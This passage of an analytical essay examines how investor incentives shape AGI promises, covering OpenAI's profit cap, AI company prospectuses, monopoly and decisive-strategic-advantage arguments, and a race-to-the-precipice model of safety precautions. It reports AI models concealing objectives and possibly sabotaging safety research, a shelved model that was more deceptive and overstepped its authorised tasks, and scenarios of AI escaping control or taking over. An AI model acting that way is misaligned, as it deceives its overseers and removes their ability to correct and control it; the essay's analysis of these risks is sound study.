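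A founder can estimate the $1 trillion prize from published statistics on wages or software spending, but nobody can estimate the 1 per cent chance of success that way, because there is no record of earlier attempts. If the true chance were 0.4 per cent, the long shot would be worth only $4 billion and the safer plan would be worth more, but no investor could tell which figure was right. A founder who wants a higher price will therefore get further by enlarging the prize than by defending the odds. A machine that can do every job is about as large a prize as anyone can describe, and it would be much easier to sell to investors than Chiang's superintelligence, which spends its time on incomprehensible theorems.

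### OpenAI's definition, its profit cap and the $100 billion test

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI by "economically valuable work". The value of such a system is easy to express in money, because employers already pay for work. Money may have influenced the wording, since OpenAI's founders had discussed setting up a for-profit company in 2017, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI was still entirely a non-profit when it adopted the charter, and the idea had an academic precedent. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist with no product to sell, proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress in AI by the fraction of human jobs machines could do acceptably.

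In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Two months later Sam Altman said at a StrictlyVC event that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. He defended the cap by saying that a successful OpenAI could perhaps "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", which no single group of investors should own. In physics, a light cone contains everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach. Although Altman was justifying a limit on profit, his remark comes closer to Chiang's absolute monopoly than anything Chiang quoted.

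The cap could reverse the earlier calculation. If an investor can buy 5 per cent of either company for $50 million, the long shot gives her a 1 per cent chance of a share worth $50 billion. Without a cap, that stake is worth $500 million on paper, compared with $250 million for the stake in the safer company. A cap of 100 times her investment limits her return to $5 billion, and a 1 per cent chance of that is worth $50 million. The safer stake is still worth $250 million, so she has much less reason to prefer the more ambitious company.

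Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and, as Belsunces Gonçalves notes, announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023. Its licence covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The definition of AGI therefore affected Microsoft's access to the technology it was paying for. An early declaration would have hurt Microsoft, and the $100 billion profit test made one much harder. According to The Information, which reported the test in December 2024, the figure was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive.

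Belsunces Gonçalves takes the test as a sign that AGI's economic rationale rests more on speculation than on proven abilities. Its practical purpose in the contract was to delay the legal recognition of AGI until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay the investors in full.

Investors then got OpenAI to change its structure. SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. In October OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The non-profit kept control of the board and about 26 per cent of the company, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. A panel of independent experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights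 to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived.

The change gives the non-profit more money if OpenAI does moderately well, but much less if OpenAI does what it was founded to do. Suppose that investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company produced $500 billion for its owners, the old arrangement could have left the non-profit with nothing, while a 26 per cent share would bring it $130 billion. If the company produced $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but would now receive $2.6 trillion, plus any gain from its right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

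Altman said in May 2025 that OpenAI's cap on investors' profits made sense when a single AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. That may be true, but a company whose investors wanted the cap removed would say the same thing. OpenAI's history is good evidence that money changed who would benefit from AGI, but weaker evidence that it changed what OpenAI's researchers thought AGI would be.

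### SpaceX and the market for everybody's work

By 2026 the largest promises were appearing in documents for public investors. In April The Star (2026) carried a Reuters report that SpaceX hoped to raise about $75 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion. SpaceX had bought xAI, Musk's AI company, on 2 February, less than four months before it published its prospectus on 20 May, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, breaks down the yearly revenue that SpaceX said was available:

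| Market | Claimed size |
|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Satellite internet and mobile service | $1.6 trillion |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $760 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion |
| Space | $370 billion |

SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, about one fifteen-hundredth of the total, and most of it came from satellite internet. Yet Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported that the company was selling itself to investors as an AI business.

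SpaceX's figure, in the first row of the table, is too large to come from software budgets. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes an analyst who says that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. That is about a fifteenth of SpaceX's figure. Anthropic's reported estimate of $30 trillion suggests that such figures come from the value of human work, since it covered all the work that AI models could do. In *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026), the investor Alex Brunicki explained that the market for a product that replaces human work from start to finish is the labour market. This reasoning treats the work in OpenAI's definition of AGI as potential revenue.

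Wages are a poor guide to that revenue, however. If an AI can do a $50-an-hour job and several companies sell similar AIs, competition might push the price down to $2. At that rate, $22.7 trillion worth of human work would bring in about $900 billion. Customers would buy more at lower prices, so the market wouldn't shrink by that much. But a company that counts today's wages as its potential revenue assumes it can charge nearly as much as people do, which it could do for long only if it had few competitors.

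Brunicki expected professional investors to ignore the headline figure and forecast sales from contracts and existing products, but he thought small investors were more likely to take it literally. Small investors were an important part of the audience, since Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares in its own offering for them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

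### Anthropic's warning and its business plan

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The company explains on the cover that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An independent trust can elect a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Buyers of the shares were therefore paying for part of the company's future profits, with little power over how it earned them. Musk's special shares give him similar control of SpaceX.

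About 94 pages of Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a badly aligned model could sabotage that work or the training of its successors. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, an unusually frank admission that the price of its products leaves out part of their possible cost.

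A warning like this can impress investors with the product's power, but it also protects the company legally. Investors can sue over an important omission from a prospectus, so companies list nearly everything that could go wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought the share sale had made Anthropic sound calmer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that existential risk gets only brief mentions and that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks it wants a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, fundraising has softened the frightening part of the picture, the opposite of what critics who see the warnings as advertising would expect.

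Mowshowitz considers "closing the loop" Anthropic's core business plan, and he reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage when AI agents can build and train their own successors. In June, Anthropic said this had not yet happened but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for (Fortune, 2026). It also said it would favour a pause in development if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms.

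In a video made for investors in November, Anthropic presented Good's intelligence explosion as a commercial advantage. Willison (2026) transcribed the part in which Tom Brown, one of the founders, describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally good model with less computing power. A fourfold multiplier lets 25 chips do the work of 100, and two of them, if they combine fully, let 100 chips do the work of 1,600. Brown says that Claude will eventually discover multipliers by itself, so they will arrive faster and faster, and competitors will find the resulting advantage hard to copy.

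The multiplication is correct, but the lead may not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make computing about three times as effective every year across the field. At that pace, a typical competitor would catch up with a secret fourfold advantage in about 15 months, unless Anthropic had found more improvements by then. Those could also become harder to find, as new ideas do in Restrepo's growth model. In one impressive example from Brown, a model this year got Claude running on a new type of chip in three days with almost no human help, a job that used to take dozens of engineers several months.

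The State of Brand noted that Anthropic published its June essay on self-improvement four days after confidentially filing for its share sale, and doubted that this was a coincidence. It argued that a company seeking a valuation near $1 trillion needed an advantage that would compound. The timing is suspicious, but it can help explain only why Anthropic published the essay that week. AI theorists had known the idea of self-improving AI for decades, and Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, describes Anthropic as trying to turn it from a subject of science fiction and internet forums into an operating plan. Investors gave Anthropic a reason to do this, but falling research costs would be a reason even for a company that never sold shares.

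### Why a growing company needs another story

Cory Doctorow attributes the pressure for such stories to the way stock markets price growth. In a 2025 talk, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, he argues that investors pay far more for each dollar of profit at a company they expect to grow than at one they consider mature. A growing company can use its highly valued shares in place of cash to hire people and buy other firms. Once it has won nearly all of its market, it has little room left to grow and risks losing this advantage. Its executives therefore need to point to another market, and Doctorow sees the metaverse, cryptocurrency and AI as successive attempts to do so.

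A standard formula shows how much is at stake. If a company pays out all its profit, the profit grows at a rate *g* for ever, and investors want a return of *r*, the shares are worth

price = next year's profit ÷ (*r* − *g*)

A company that will earn $10 billion next year is worth $333 billion to investors who want an 8 per cent return and expect profits to grow by 5 per cent a year. If they stop expecting any growth, it is worth $125 billion, even though next year's earnings are the same. Something like this happened to Facebook's parent company, Meta, in February 2022, when it reported a slight fall in daily users and gave a weak forecast. Its shares lost more than $230 billion of value in a day.

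In Doctorow's account, AI companies' pitch is that an employer will dismiss a worker, keep half her salary and pay the other half to the AI company. That market would be larger than any the industry has won so far. SpaceX fits his theory well. It has launched more than 80 per cent of the mass sent into orbit each year since 2023, so it can't grow much by winning launches from rivals, and it estimates that the whole space market is worth only $370 billion a year. Meta also fits, since Zuckerberg renamed the company after the metaverse in 2021 and set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. However, he controls most of Meta's votes, so shareholders could not have forced either decision on him.

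Anthropic fits less well, because its existing business is still growing very fast. Its difficulty is that the share price already assumes much more growth. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

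In October, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* what a buyer would earn at a rumoured price of $2 trillion, assuming that after the first year revenue grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. With first-year revenue of $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2 to 4.5 per cent a year over ten years, less than the roughly 5 per cent available on American government bonds. With $193 billion, the return would be 11.4 to 13.9 per cent a year. The lower final price raises these returns by nearly three percentage points a year, but they still depend heavily on a single year's growth.

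Spending commitments add to the pressure. Estimates of what Anthropic has agreed to pay for computing range from more than $530 billion to about $800 billion. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, quoted by Fried, puts the figure at $637 billion, which would come to $64 billion to $80 billion a year if spread evenly over eight to ten years. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter. Many customers can leave whenever they like, but the computing contracts include minimum payments. Executives who have signed such contracts need rapid growth even if they did not want it before.

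Doctorow's theory explains the demand for a new story, but it would apply equally well to the metaverse, which investors abandoned, so it doesn't explain why superintelligence has held their attention longer. That may be because the technology works, or because nobody can yet show that it doesn't.

### Deep hype and its four kinds of speculation

Belsunces Gonçalves develops the second possibility. Ordinary hype surrounds a product, lasts a short time and often ends in disappointment once people can try it. He uses the term "deep hype" for AGI's promises, which can't be checked and can keep investors excited for as long as the date stays undefined. Vagueness helps because a company that promises general intelligence can change its mind about the applications, whereas one that promises insulin has to produce it.

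He attributes much of this to venture capital, which he calls speculative in four ways. Investors imagine markets that don't exist yet, fund unprofitable companies in the hope of radical growth, and bet on technology that nobody has built. They also speculate ethically, presenting investments in fields such as AI safety or space colonies as ways to protect humanity's future, which can make an extreme gamble look like a duty.

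Promoters make a machine that doesn't exist seem real by using what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions. These are scenarios, metaphors and prototypes that people treat as more than fiction because they come from scientists and engineers. Such fictions can help create what they describe. If enough investors believe that AGI will need gigantic data centres, companies will build them, which will make the forecast look more credible.

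Belsunces Gonçalves's theory is less helpful for telling a fiction from a forecast. He writes that AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of generative AI. But we would also see this progress if AGI were on its way, and progress can't count against a theory that says it feeds the hype. The theory is easier to test if we separate promises with deadlines from those without. Most of the examples below come from his paper.

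| Promise | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg (2011): a 50 per cent chance of AGI | 2028 | Two years left |
| Dario Amodei (2024): AI that outdoes Nobel prizewinners in most fields, proves unsolved theorems and works alone for days | Possibly 2026, possibly much later | AI has proved such theorems and finishes some day-long tasks; its superiority in most fields is in dispute |
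| Sam Altman (2024): superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | Three thousand days end in 2032, five thousand in 2038 |
| Sam Altman (2025): dramatically lower prices for many goods | None | Nobody can say when he would be wrong |
| Demis Hassabis (2025): cures for terrible diseases, new energy sources and a colonised galaxy | A start around 2030 | Too early to judge |

Deep hype describes the last two rows well and the first rather badly. Legg has kept the same date for 15 years, whereas a promoter who wanted to avoid being checked would have moved it. Amodei's promise is mixed, because he named testable abilities but allowed so much time that failure in 2026 would not have counted against him.

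### Revenue and results in 2026

In 2025, Belsunces Gonçalves cited the view that AGI had no clear route to profit. Anthropic's revenue, however, rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a summary of the company's prospectus by the Chinese business site Huxiu. Its computing and infrastructure costs equalled 160 per cent of revenue in 2025 and 48 per cent in the first half of 2026.

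Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year. By the usual measure, operating profit, the company made $974 million in the second quarter but lost $693 million over the half-year. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that its 2025 operating loss was more than $8 billion.

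Customers who pay by usage are buying what a model can do now, so their spending is better evidence than investors' money that the product is useful, but it isn't evidence of superintelligence. Half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of those customers' expenses in the third quarter. Businesses that had replaced most of their staff with AI would be spending much more. Anthropic's total revenue is about 0.2 per cent of the $30 trillion market it reportedly described.

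Some AI revenue also comes from other AI companies. Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX for computing to reach $3.1 billion a month. A full year at that rate would bring SpaceX about twice its 2025 revenue, and would seem to confirm SpaceX's claim that AI is its great opportunity. But Anthropic can afford the payments partly because investors believed its account of the future. Either company can also cancel with 90 days' notice. If confidence in one company's promise fell, the other's sales could fall too.

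Tests of what AI can do depend less on investors' moods. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put this at up to 27 hours for the best public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and found that it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and a 50 per cent success rate is low for a business. A project that needs three such tasks, each succeeding independently, would succeed only one time in eight.

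AI has also helped settle major open problems in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems. Researchers had based many other results on it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture in Minsky's example, followed in November, also with AI's help. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on a promoter's enthusiasm, so these achievements are hard to dismiss as fiction. But they don't show that AI can run a company. In the same weeks, the agents in Andon Labs' latest test were losing money on their online businesses.

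The near-term promises have held up much better than most sceptics expected. There is no comparable evidence for the distant ones, such as an economy without human work or an AI that improves itself faster and faster without people. The near-term successes should make us somewhat more willing to believe the distant promises, because the same people made both and the later machines would build on the earlier ones. But we can't infer from those successes whether progress will continue long enough to fulfil the distant promises.

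### A promise can raise money and still be true

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s shows why the truth of a promise should be judged separately from the motive for making it. Companies laying fibre-optic cable told investors that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found from the available figures that it was roughly doubling each year. Investors had paid for far too much cable, and WorldCom, whose subsidiary had helped to spread the claim, went bankrupt in 2002. The larger promise, that the internet would change how people shop, work and talk to each other, turned out to be true, but many who believed it still lost their savings.

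An AI prospectus could exaggerate the growth rate and still be correct in forecasting superintelligence. Investors who backed an honest forecast could still be ruined if several companies succeeded at about the same time and competition passed most of the gains on to customers.

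## Competition and the aim of market dominance

A company can keep the gains from AI for itself if its customers have no alternative supplier. Peter Thiel urged founders to aim for that position in *Competition Is for Losers*, an extract from his book *Zero to One* that The Wall Street Journal published in September 2014. In the same year, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. Chiang treated monopoly and world control as one ambition when he compared the imagined AI's defeat of its rivals to a start-up's dream of monopoly.

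### Thiel's case for monopoly

Thiel starts from the difference between creating value and capturing it. In 2012 American airlines charged an average of $178 for a one-way trip and made 37 cents of profit on it, or about 0.2 per cent. Google had much less revenue but kept 21 per cent of it as profit. Thiel attributes the gap to the airlines having to compete with one another. In a passage that the Benton Institute reproduces, he wrote that Google hasn't competed in search since it left Microsoft and Yahoo behind in the early 2000s.

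Thiel uses "monopoly" to mean a company so good at what it does that no other company offers a close substitute. Crossing Wall Street's *Competition and Monopolies* points out that this isn't the legal definition, and criticizes Thiel's picture of ordinary competitive business as too bleak. Thiel accepts that a monopolist would merely collect rent in a world where nothing changed. He defends monopolies in a changing world because their profits pay for long-term plans and because new monopolies displace old ones, as Microsoft's software displaced IBM's hardware.

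Other Silicon Valley investors disagreed. Reid Hoffman, who worked with Thiel at PayPal and later co-founded LinkedIn, thought Thiel had made his case so skillfully that it would soon become conventional wisdom. Hoffman (2014) wrote in *Entrepreneurship And Competition In Peter Thiel's Zero To One* that this "would be a shame."

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the larger prize a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder dominate everyone else completely. The holder, which might be a company, a government or the AI itself, wouldn't have to use the advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, and it didn't use them to conquer the world. Bostrom doubted that the same scruples and internal disagreements would hold back an AI.

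Both doctrines rely on a lead that compounds. A search engine with more users can learn more about what people want, and so attract still more users. A lead in self-improving AI would grow in a similar way. How far the leader pulls ahead depends on how capability grows. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, with one always three months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always 1.19 times as capable as the follower. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, the leader starts out 1.13 times as capable as the follower, but is twice as capable after 21 months and four times as capable after 23.

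A short lead could therefore become decisive, but only if AI research speeds up that sharply before frictions slow it down.

A monopoly is less secure than a decisive strategic advantage. A monopolist needs customers, and courts to enforce its contracts. A legislature can tax it or break it up. A new competitor can also make its product obsolete, which is the reason Thiel gives for not worrying about monopolies. Someone with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore legislatures and block new competitors.

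### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of its founders' private messages, and OpenAI chose others to publish, so the public record is selective. But most of the messages date from before OpenAI took any investors' money, so they are better evidence of what the founders believed than a prospectus would be.

In the earliest email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, from May 2015, Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The following February, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

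In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, listed what it needed to build safe AGI. The list included an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which OpenAI might get through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras. Two months later, during talks about creating a for-profit company, he and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They argued that since they and Musk all feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could create one. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about this partly because they were thinking of their own shares.

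These messages are closer to Bostrom's arguments than to Thiel's. The founders say little about prices or customers. They wanted a lead mainly to stop someone else from getting one. When Musk looked likely to control that lead, he alarmed his partners as much as Hassabis did.

Some of the messages are evidence against an aim of dominance. In 2016 Brockman suggested that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check, which is an argument against having a single leader. In January 2018 he wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race.

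### What the trial added

The case came to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had all the money, computers and talent, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*. The judge observed that Musk was now building a company in the same field, despite the risks he described. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's real concern had been beating Google, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

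Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, supported the lawyer's version. He recalled a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk said he was leaving because OpenAI was too slow in overtaking DeepMind and he wanted to go faster on his own. Achiam told him that a race to AGI was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Piedmont Exedra reports that Achiam also admitted to holding more than $10 million of OpenAI's shares, which gave him a financial reason to portray Musk unfavorably.

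Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified for Musk's side at $5,000 an hour. He said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead, and that this "winner take all" contest was itself a danger to humanity.

After two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)), so it decided none of this. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

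Anthropic put a similar belief to investors in 2023, when it was trying to raise $300 million. In its pitch, which TechCrunch obtained and AIwire (2023) quoted, the company predicted that AI models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This prediction combines the two doctrines, since a monopolist offers investors a lead that nobody can catch. However, "anyone" might mean every other company, or only newcomers outside the leading group.

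### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to examine how belief in such a prize would affect safety. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses its level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

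A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time, which is worth 0.5. Now one of them considers cutting its precautions to 0.9. It would win 59.5 per cent of the time, and nine in ten of those wins would be safe:

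0.595 × 0.9 = 0.536

That is better than 0.5, so the team cuts. The other team reasons in the same way. With both at 0.9, neither has an advantage and each can expect only 0.45, but cutting a little further again improves a team's prospects. They stop when both reach 0.5, where each can expect 0.25. From there, a team that went down to 0.4 would expect 0.238, and one that went back up to 0.6 would expect 0.243. Although neither team wants a disaster, together they have raised the chance of one to 50 per cent and halved their own prospects.

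In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability settle at

*s* = μ ÷ (*en*)

where *n* is the number of teams, or at full precautions if the formula gives more than 1. Halving the enmity in the example would therefore remove the risk altogether. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With *e* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

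| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less, which makes every race safer. Adding teams makes a race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the winner of a large field is probably a strong team that saw no need to cut corners.

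Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second-strongest, so it will take very few if a rival is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They thus favour concentration, as Thiel does, but for safety instead of profit. Their model does not cover how the merged team would treat everyone else. It also assumes that precautions never help a team win, that nobody learns from earlier, smaller accidents, and that the first AI settles the contest permanently.

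### One winner or several

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the last of these assumptions on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to reach the point where each improvement made the next one easier, and then to outgrow the rest of the world within weeks or less. He cited human evolution as one precedent, since human brains are built much like chimpanzees' but differ enough that humans have reached the Moon.

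Hanson agreed that AI could make growth much faster, but he doubted that the growth would stay in one place. Farming and industry had each sped up the world economy enormously. Their pioneers became rich but did not leave everyone else behind permanently, because others copied them and traded with them. Hanson expected an AI project to depend on outsiders for most of its tools and knowledge, and he expected its own discoveries to leak out.

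The market of late 2026 looks more like Hanson's forecast. *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, five points above the previous best. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this was a lead of roughly four months. Six days later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third that month (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Models that anyone can download are some months behind. The best of them in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

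In a 2018 exchange from the founders' emails that gives part of the explanation, the researcher Andrej Karpathy told Musk that other laboratories could copy a published algorithm almost immediately, so an advantage had to come from scale. Scale is too expensive for most companies, but several can afford it. Anthropic's prediction to investors has therefore held up reasonably well if it referred only to newcomers to the leading group, but badly if it also covered OpenAI and Google.

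Yudkowsky could answer that AI has not yet reached his threshold. The calculation for two laboratories three months apart gives him some support, since the leader's advantage hardly changes for most of the two years and then grows very quickly. Rankings of released models also leave out any lead that a company keeps private. Close competition in 2026 is good evidence against the claim that any early lead compounds, but weak evidence about what would happen once AI could do AI research without people.

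### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The race model predicts that competitors will cut precautions. Anthropic's safety policy is the best-documented case. From September 2023 the company said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment.

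Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one paused while the rest went on with weaker safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company also had reasons that were less about its rivals. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't call them safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous either. Governments had moved slowly. No company could achieve some of the protection Anthropic had in mind for later models alone, such as security against the most capable state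 hackers.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers on AI governance, point out that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They add that the old rules gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would have been so damaging. The new policy doesn't lower any existing safeguard, and it requires regular reports on the overall risk. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

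An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists what the company will still do, depending on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This closely matches the model's result for teams that know one another's capability, in which the leader is as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic's condition for delay would seldom be met in a market as evenly matched as that of November 2026. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

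Competition had earlier encouraged safety measures. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have done so. Companies give up much less by publishing a policy than by pausing, however, so this is evidence that they will copy precautions that require little sacrifice.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced a public statement against the company in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Steven Pinker, who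 thinks the fear of a robot takeover is a projection, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, also signed. These signatories disagree widely about the danger, but they evidently agree that a company shouldn't exploit its reputation for safety while racing to build self-improving AI.

It is unfair to say that Anthropic changed its policy "quietly", because the company published a long explanation the same day. The accusation of racing is harder to answer, because that explanation depends on there being a race.

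### OpenAI's delay and the proposals for shared limits

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

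The race model doesn't account for this decision, because in it precautions only slow a team down. But customers don't want an agent that deceives them, so a company can lose sales by releasing one. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The decision is some evidence that a company will accept a delay of a few weeks for safety, but little evidence about whether it would accept a delay of a year.

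On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that the leading laboratories slow down together and limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and how each laboratory would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing the next limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman, who once spoke of capturing the value of the whole light cone, now praised commercial competition because it "helps prevent a concentration of power".

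Such an agreement would benefit both teams in the worked example, raising each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5 if they could trust each other to take full precautions. But either could still get 0.536 by cheating slightly, so they would need a way to check each other's compliance.

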